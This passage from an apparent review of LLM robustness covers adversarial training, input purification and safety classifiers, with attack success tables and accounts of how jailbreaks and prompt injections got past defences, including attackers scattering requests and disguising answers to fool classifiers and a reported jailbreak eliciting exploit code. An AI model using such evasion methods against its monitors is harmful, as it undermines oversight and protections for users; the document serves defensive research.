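for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. When both sides double their spending, the attack success rate rises. The slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. With adversarial training, each increase in size raised the compute an attacker needed relative to the defender. Howe and colleagues conclude that, if this trend continues, defence could take less compute than attack for large enough models. They trained against GCG, and note that training against a latent-space attack, which takes less compute, might shift the trend further in defenders'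 favour.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation in total. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times as large would need about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Its pretraining would need ten times as much, because all Pythia models learned from the same amount of text, so adversarial training would take up a smaller share of the total. The training recipe varied with model size, which makes the exponent less certain, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

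These results suggest that a modest amount of training can give a model a first layer of resistance, but that more of the same training is not a promising way to make resistance near-perfect. They also measure the attacker's effort on a single input. Someone who wants to get 1,000 emails past the filter has to repeat that effort for each email, unless one suffix works on many of them, while the defender only has to train the model once.

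Work on images shows how far heavy spending can go. Bartoldson and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a scaling law to the loss under attack. For pictures of perfect quality it has the form

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. More parameters and pictures shrink the first two terms, but nothing shrinks E.

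Using the law, they matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. With more computation, they raised accuracy under attack by about three percentage points, to 73.71%. The law also predicted that accuracy under attack would plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors.

Invalid pictures account for part of the remaining gap. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had removed the original object or made it look like something else. Without the invalid pictures, the model scored 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. Ten years after the panda attack, a large gap remained even on a toy problem, and money alone could not close it in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues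 call for better training algorithms, better network designs and a sounder definition of a valid attack.

### Adversarial training in products

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used adversarial training to protect Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. The company had a strong reason to do so, because an attacker could build a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

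The team generated a wide range of simulated conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. Automated attacks then produced thousands of working injections that made the model send a user's private data to the attacker. For each injection, the team generated a safe answer in which the model ignores the injection and does what the user asked. It trained Gemini on these pairs and also applied reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but left out the calendar tool, to test whether the resistance carried over to a tool not used in training.

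The table shows how often the best injection from each of three attacks extracted a passport number, with new attacks built against each model.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, which tries random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |
| Actor-critic, in which models write and criticise injections | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
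| TAP, in which a model explores many rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly eliminated the random-token attack, even against a tool not covered in training. That attack resembles GCG but needs no gradients, and the team had found it more efficient than GCG in early tests. Attacks in ordinary language remained effective. TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test and found its best injection in 2,160 queries, half as many as it needed against the older model.

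Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in more than its adversarial training, so comparing the two cannot isolate the training's effect. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini 2.5 is more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language because it is more capable. If so, the training helped more than the table shows. The company treats training as one of several layers of defense. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training, was 10.8%.

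OpenAI takes a similar approach with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. In December 2025 it described an automated attacker that searches for new prompt injections, which the company uses to train updated versions of the agent.

### Resistance to attacks outside the training set

Critics object that a model learns to resist the attacks it trained on and little else. *MixAT* (2025) compared several training methods on Zephyr-7B, including R2D2, which trains a model on GCG suffixes. GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model, but persuasive rewordings of the same requests succeeded 65% of the time.

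| Training method | Broken by GCG | Broken by at least one attack | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous (word vectors) | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rewordings only | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT (rewordings and word vectors) | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG added | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

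Like R2D2, the model trained only on rewordings resisted the kind of attack it was trained on much better than a different kind. Only 2.5% of persuasive rewordings succeeded against it, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. Howe and colleagues found a similar limit in their classifiers. Training on attacks at the end of the text gave the larger models good protection against attacks inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks placed at the beginning. Safety training can even make a model more vulnerable to an unfamiliar attack, as it did for the Qwen3 model against GCG.

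Researchers have responded by training models on a wider range of attacks. MixAT rewords a harmful request and then attacks the word vectors of the new version, so the model trains on both kinds of change. The share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell to 15%, at a cost similar to that of continuous training, which uses only the vector attacks. Adding GCG halved the share to 7.5% but made training eight times as expensive. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on only 40 requests, so small differences between them mean little.

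Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace the problem to the training examples rather than the attacks. A model may withstand an optimised suffix and then comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. These are natural requests that the training set happened not to include, not exploits of a quirk in that model. Earlier work had improved the inner maximum of the min-max objective while averaging over too narrow a set of examples.

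Hu and colleagues' remedy uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given an answer. They give it a harmful answer, generate 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, and keep the 16 most effective. They repeat this for about 100 harmful behaviours to get 1,600 training prompts, then run continuous adversarial training on them. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

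A theorem also limits how much the average loss under attack can differ between generated prompts and real ones. If the loss never exceeds M, and the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of prompts differ by at most ε, then the two averages differ by at most 2Mε. If M is 10 and ε is 0.05, for example, they differ by at most 1. Nobody can measure ε for all the ways people might phrase a harmful request, so the theorem supports the approach without guaranteeing the safety of any particular model.

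### The cost to general ability

Training against attacks can make a model less useful. Bartoldson and colleagues' best image model classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary models get nearly 100%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that allowing larger changes to the word vectors during training made a model harder to attack but less capable. At the extreme, their models resisted attacks very well but were useless.

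In language models, the damage often appears as refusals that common tests miss. The R2D2 version of Zephyr scored 56.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the original scored 56.2%. Yet in *MixAT*'s tests, the R2D2 version answered only 30% of a set of plainly harmless requests, while the original answered all of them. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to chat formatting, which marks a message as part of a chat and which knowledge tests usually leave out. The model had learned to refuse mainly when that formatting was present. They also found that R2D2 and their own models reacted to the style of a request as well as its content, and could refuse a harmless command while answering a harmful question.

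Newer methods reduce this loss of usefulness but do not eliminate it. Continuous training brought the share of plainly harmless requests answered back to 97.5%, but the model still refused about half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 model lost 2.5 percentage points on MMLU and complied with 99.8% of their harmless requests. *MixAT* reports a worse result for a published Llama-3 model with latent training, which answered 64% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98% before training. Google DeepMind reports no unacceptable loss in Gemini 2.5, whose score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models. A large developer can mix adversarial examples into a much broader training programme than an academic team can, which may explain some of the difference.

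### One jailbreak against many models

An attacker needs only one reusable jailbreak, while a defender has to train every new model. The attacker's advantage is greatest with attacks in ordinary language. Hu and colleagues argue that these attacks transfer between models because developers train on much of the same text, whereas GCG suffixes exploit the peculiarities of one model and generally do not transfer. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their Llama-3 model by hand and found it relatively hard to jailbreak, though some wordings still worked.

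But transfer also helps the defender. The prompts that Hu and colleagues generated against one Llama-3 model worked on five others, including two with existing defences, so a developer can reuse them when training the next model. Google DeepMind did something similar when it used attacks on earlier Gemini models to train Gemini 2.5. Injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on its successor. Attackers who started afresh did much better, as the results for TAP show, but they had to search again. The developer has to repeat only the final training for each model, which takes little compute with word-vector attacks.

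Repeated training works best for models that a developer hosts, because the developer can replace the weights on its servers and give every user the improved version at once. It cannot replace the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak discovered a year after release will keep working on all of those unmonitored copies, so the developer has to train the model before release to resist attacks that do not yet exist.

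## The case for cleaning inputs before the model reads them

Input purification changes the request rather than the model, so a developer can put a purifier in front of any model, including one it cannot retrain, and can replace the purifier without changing the model's weights. Supporters also argue that purification does not require knowing the attack in advance. Gradient-based attacks tune an input so finely to one model that a small change to the input often makes the attack fail.

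*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared robustness training with input cleaning on attacks the defender had not prepared for. A classifier trained against small changes in pixel brightness got 49.0% of pictures right under that attack, but only 4.8% when the attacker slightly shifted the pixels' positions. An ordinary classifier given pictures cleaned by the paper's purifier, DiffPure, got 70.0% and 55.0% right under the same two attacks.

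### How DiffPure cleans a picture

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier starts by mixing the incoming picture with noise:

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

x is the picture, z is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures mentioned earlier, α was about 0.9. At that setting the picture keeps 95% of its strength, and the noise is typically about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make to a pixel. The diffusion model then removes the noise in about 100 small steps, and the classifier reads the result. Because the diffusion model learned from clean pictures, it should rebuild the object and leave out the attacker's pattern.

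The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without erasing the object. At the chosen setting, DiffPure's classifier correctly labeled 89.0% of unaltered pictures and 70.64% of attacked ones. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, correctly labeled 65.24% of attacked pictures.

Purification leaves attacked pictures further from the originals than the attack did, so it does not work quite as its designers described. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that the attack moved pictures by 1.08 units on average, and purification left them 3.64 units away. They trace DiffPure's robustness to two other effects, compression and randomness. Compression gives real protection because, for any fixed draw of the noise, the purifier maps slightly different versions of a picture to nearly the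 same output, so the attacker's change has less effect. Randomness makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to push the pixels, but this protection may disappear when the attacker calculates better.

### Paraphrasing and voting on text

The simplest purifier for text is a second language model that paraphrases the request. A suffix from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) depends on its exact tokens, so it rarely works after rewording, while an ordinary question usually keeps its meaning. Paraphrasing works less well when the exact wording matters, as in a request to correct a piece of code.

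*SmoothLLM* (2023) randomly changes characters in the request. Altering even one character can change the tokens the model reads, and altering 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes cut their success rate below 1% for two of the three kinds of change tested. The full method makes several copies of the request, alters each at random, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority of the answers.

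Voting strengthens whichever result is already more common. Suppose a jailbreak has a 20% chance of surviving the changes in each copy, independently of the others. With ten copies, it survives in a majority only 0.6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it survives in a majority 97% of the time, so voting helps the attacker. The method therefore works only against attacks that the changes usually break. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes work well against GCG but only moderately against PAIR's fluent rewordings, and that they make ordinary answers worse. The paper proposes changes that preserve the meaning of each copy.

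*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that SmoothLLM can wrap around any language model but adds computation to every request. Running ten copies of a prompt takes about ten model calls, and so about ten times the computation, though the copies can run in parallel so that the user need not wait ten times as long. The word-vector training run of Xhonneux and colleagues took about as much computation as 830,000 forward passes. If requests are of similar length, SmoothLLM's nine extra calls per request would use that much after about 92,000 requests.

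Purifying images takes even more time relative to the task. On one graphics processor, Nie and colleagues' classifier took 0.055 seconds per image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, a 190-fold increase. They acknowledge that this rules out real-time use.

### Removing instructions from what an agent reads

An AI agent that uses tools such as email reads text written by strangers, and several recent filters try to remove prompt injections from that text before the agent reads it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) defines the aim as removing injected instructions while keeping as much of the harmless, relevant text as possible. Its filter finds a suspicious sentence and removes it along with any suspicious sentences next to it. *CausalArmor* (2026) has a language model rewrite what a tool returned, keeping only the facts relevant to the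 user's request.

Long free text is harder to filter, because a user who wants a summary of an email needs the whole email. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) handles this case with a trial run, in which the model reads the email and the system checks whether the model tries to use a tool. If it does, the system can block the email or have the model cut the passages that triggered the attempt. Otherwise, the email goes through. This check would miss an injection that only distorts the model's answer, such as the line hidden in a job applicant's CV.

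*SPILLWAY* (2026) filters inputs with fixed rules, which avoids extra model calls. The rules remove, for example, text in a tool's output that addresses the agent about its task, and statements that a payee's bank account has changed. The filter is meant to keep the agent working on the user's task, which it might otherwise abandon after reading an injection. A separate part of the system blocks harmful actions. One of the filter's rules matches the format that a benchmark uses for its injections, so success on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the filter works on injections in other formats.

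*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that pattern-matching filters look for a finite set of patterns, while attackers can phrase or disguise an instruction in endless ways. A filter built on a language model can recognise more phrasings, but that model also has to read the injection and may follow it.

### DiffPure's robustness under better attacks

Researchers have tested image purifiers much more thoroughly than text filters, and the results for one of them, DiffPure, fell sharply as attacks improved. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against attackers who knew about it, estimating the gradient through the cleaning process by solving a second equation. This method saves memory but introduces numerical errors.

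Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient directly through a version of the cleaning with fewer steps. Under projected gradient descent, they measured DiffPure's accuracy at 74.38% with the old gradient and 46.84% with the new one. The accuracy of GDMP, a related purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, computed the gradient through every cleaning step, added a loss that disrupts the intermediate pictures, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Yuezhang and Wei cite a similar estimate, 45.83%, from *ADBM* (2024). All three results put DiffPure well below the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat.

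Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the earlier gradient code and objected to the scoring. Most tests cleaned the final attacked picture once and checked the label. But DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacker can try again with the same picture. An attack that fools the classifier on 10% of draws has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues therefore counted a picture as safe only if the classifier labelled it correctly after all ten cleanings. They also tested a stronger defence that takes a majority vote over the cleanings.

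The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that DiffPure's classifier got right under attack. The last three rows use a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%.

| Test | Attack and scoring | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Approximate gradient | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Gradient through fewer cleaning steps | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gradient through every step | 46.88% |
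| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradient, right in all ten cleanings | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradient, majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes, majority of 128 | 3.13% |

The attack in the last row spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which DiffPure's noise does not hide well. It limits how different the picture looks, by a standard measure of visual similarity, rather than the change to each pixel, so its result is not strictly comparable with the others. The altered pictures still look normal, however. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, since the same attack left it with 0.78% accuracy.

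A newer purifier, MimicDiffusion, lost even more accuracy. It builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy under attack, but their gradient calculation missed the path through the guide. When Kassis and colleagues included that path, only 2.73% of pictures were classified correctly after every cleaning, and 25.78% were classified correctly by a majority vote across cleanings.

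Purification's supporters have responded with new designs such as *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), which combines a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels and adjusts the picture step by step towards the result. Against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, TARO's best version scored 90.10% and DiffPure scored zero. Wesego and Rooshenas ran this test three times on 64 pictures, and nobody else has yet confirmed the result by attacking TARO. That version also includes a model of what attacks look like, trained on generated attacks, so it depends more on the type of attack than purification usually does. The version without the attack model scored 88.27% when the attack used a shortcut for the gradient and 71.09% under a different attack that followed the whole process, a drop that resembles DiffPure's early history.

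### Computation as part of the protection

DiffPure's early results were high partly because computing an exact gradient took so much memory. Software normally computes a gradient by storing every layer's intermediate results. DiffPure runs a deep network about 100 times in a row, so the attacker has to store the results of thousands of layers. Many researchers avoided this by running the real purifier forwards, then computing the gradient as if it had returned the picture unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut works for blurring or image compression, which barely alter a picture, but not for diffusion, which alters even clean ones. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure scored 81.45% against attacks that used the shortcut.

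Kang and colleagues removed most of the memory problem by storing only the picture after each cleaning step. Their attack then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and discarding it before the next, so memory use hardly grows with the number of steps. An earlier method could not handle 30 steps on their graphics processor, while theirs handled 1,000 with a comparable running time. Kassis and colleagues then ran many random cleanings in parallel, which made the attack up to 41 times faster and the average gradient less noisy. *DiffHammer* (Wang et al., 2024) reports effective attacks within 10 to 30 rounds.

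These attacks still take significant computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors. The attack started with 64 pictures, so each took about an hour and a half of processor time. That might deter someone who has to alter thousands of pictures, but not someone who needs only one.

The same reasoning applies to SmoothLLM. To find a suffix that survives random changes, an attacker could test every candidate on ten altered copies, raising GCG's original budget tenfold to 2.56 million runs. A search method ten times as efficient would cancel that increase, but the defender would still need ten model calls for every request. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, a 2025 survey, notes that SmoothLLM showed some resistance to two adaptive attacks, but SmoothLLM's creators designed both.

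### Guarantees from certified smoothing

Certified smoothing offers protection that does not depend on how well the attacker computes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, R is 0.58. The guarantee covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented. Yuezhang and Wei note that using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy has improved these guarantees.

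This limit is about a third of what the standard CIFAR-10 test allows. In that test, the attacker may change each of a picture's 3,072 values by 0.031, which adds up to a change of size 1.74. More noise would raise the limit but make the pictures harder to recognise. Kassis and colleagues add that people cannot see some changes that exceed the certified limits, and that a certificate takes thousands of samples per picture. The sampling is necessary because the defender can only estimate p. If ten copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 50.1%, which makes R almost zero. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, that lower bound rises to 99.3% and R rises to 0.62.

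A guarantee for text has to measure the size of a change differently, for example by counting altered characters. A guarantee with such a limit might cover a short nonsense suffix, but it would not cover an attack that rewords the whole request.

### Odd strings and fluent requests

Purification suits attacks that depend on something other than their meaning, such as the exact tokens of a GCG suffix or a faint pattern in a picture. It is less suited to fluent harmful requests, because a faithful paraphrase of one is still harmful. To stop such a request, a purifier would have to judge its meaning and remove the harmful part, which would make it a classifier.

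This limits a purifier's value against jailbreaks, because attackers have easier options than odd strings, such as the ready-made templates that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested. Adversarial training also works well against odd strings, as it did for Gemini 2.5. A purifier is therefore most useful to an operator who cannot retrain the model, and less useful to a developer who has already trained against such strings.

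Input cleaning is more promising against prompt injections, even fluent ones. The user wants the facts in an email or web page and seldom needs the agent to obey instructions in it, so a filter can remove those instructions without losing what the user asked for. Filtering is harder when the user does want the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as a manager's email listing the day's tasks.

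## The case for classifiers that screen requests and answers

A fluent harmful request keeps its meaning when a purifier paraphrases it, so stopping it requires judging its content. Supporters of classifiers argue that it is easier to train a classifier to make this judgement than to train a general model to refuse correctly. A general model has to help with almost anything and still refuse dangerous requests in every wording, language and disguise, while developers can train a classifier for one narrow task.

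A classifier can also screen the answer. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer is useless unless it contains the dangerous information in a form they can understand. Output classifiers therefore help against gradient-based attacks too. A suffix from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) makes the request look odd, but the harmful answer looks like any other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists GCG among the attacks that its output classifier counters. To beat the system, an attacker needs an input that makes the main model comply and also keeps the classifier's score low.

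The other argument for classifiers is that developers can update them quickly. A classifier is a separate and usually smaller model, so a developer can retrain and replace it without changing the main model. In principle this takes days, although of two replacements that Anthropic described in 2026, one took about two weeks and the other several weeks.

### From a written policy to training data

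Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic start from what they call a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifier would block far more harmless chemistry questions.

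A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers produce more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a large pool of harmless conversations from contractors. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the constitution and generates new data, without waiting for real examples of misuse.

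### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

Chat products display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a verdict on the finished text would come too late. The 2025 output classifier produces a new score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. Training minimises

loss = λ · L + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. An estimate of 90% on a harmful answer adds 0.1 to the loss, and an estimate of 10% adds 2.3. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps keep the classifier from overfitting, and λ sets how much it counts.

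If the score passes a threshold at any token, the system stops the answer, and it has to do so immediately. During testing, an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it appear that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### Missed harm and wrongly blocked users

The classifier's threshold determines how its mistakes divide between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000 requests. About 98% of the blocked requests are then harmless, despite the low false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold might catch 99 harmful requests but raise the false-positive rate to 0.4%, so the developer would block about 35,000 more harmless requests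 to stop four more harmful ones.

Whether it is worth blocking more harmless requests to catch more attacks depends on how bad the harm is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) set its threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Anthropic instead accepted more false alarms with Claude Fable 5 when it widened the safety margin of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block.

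Sharma and colleagues built two systems at different points on this scale. They tuned the first for robustness and accepted many unnecessary refusals. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six.

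The second system, which cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4% in an automated test, was practical enough for a product. It increased the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the first, stricter system, so they don't show that the second would have held up as well.

### Cascades and probes

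Attackers in later tests broke the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how some scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which then looked innocent to a classifier that checked it without the question. The disguises made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

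They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made disguises harder to use, but the new classifier took 50% more computation than the older pair. The researchers then built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can afford many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself. The average cost of an exchange is

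cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and the large classifier and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the large one. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units.

Most of that cost came from the first stage, so the final system replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers at every layer, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

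p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

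Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 50%. The researchers instead weighted each token by the exponential of its raw score, before conversion to a probability, so that tokens that look harmless hardly count. A token with a raw score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one unusually high score would not stop an answer.

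On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block. Since the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the compute used by the earlier cascade.

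The table compares the four systems. An attack is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computation, relative to the 2025 design | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
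| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. The final system needs 3.5% of the computation that the older classifiers needed, not 3.5% of the main model's. If the older classifiers added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs, the new system adds less than 1%. With an increase that small, computation is no longer a good reason to leave a classifier out.

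The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk attack on the final system in 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but they would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Results also depend heavily on who is attacking. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

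The new design also accounts for less of the drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%, than it seems to. When the researchers recalibrated the older type of system for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### Designs at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this subject partly because it is hard. Attackers' requests closely resemble those from people defending their own systems, and somewhat resemble everyday programming. The researchers studied only what users send and left the model's answers for later work.

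Their main difficulty was with long texts. A probe that averages its scores over a whole text can miss a short harmful passage in a long one. If 20 tokens score 5 and 9,980 tokens score −1, the average is −0.99, and the text looks safe. Training on long texts would have helped but would have cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax that uses the highest score, which is 5 in this example. Other probes raise too many false alarms on long texts.

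Google's cascade allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and otherwise sends it to a full language model. The best probe alone was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the uncertain 8% of requests, the error rate was lower than that of either alone. In a separate comparison, a cascade of probe and Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, these error rates have wide uncertainty, and the new probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

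*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for subject. A fast classifier determines whether the content relates to biology, for example, and a second classifier that takes more compute then examines the content that does. Anthropic's first stage screens directly for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content. Recognising a subject is simpler, and a subject classifier should miss little as long as the subject is recognisable. However, it also sends harmless content, such as biology students' homework, to the second stage, so the compute required rises with the amount of ordinary traffic on the subject.

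### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and relied on classifiers to make it safe for the public. It gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners as Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic told users whenever this happened.

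The switch occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on wrongful disruption, not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% in the earlier tests, which counted single requests and covered fewer subjects.

Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic wrote at the time that preventing all universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

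Some users objected to the restrictions from the start. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on June 10 that Anthropic had retreated from hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A user who knows about a block can rephrase the request, switch models or complain. Complaints help a developer find false positives, and hidden limits remove that check.

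Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 Anthropic received an export control order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using both models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a blogger who was running a script to watch for the shutdown, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

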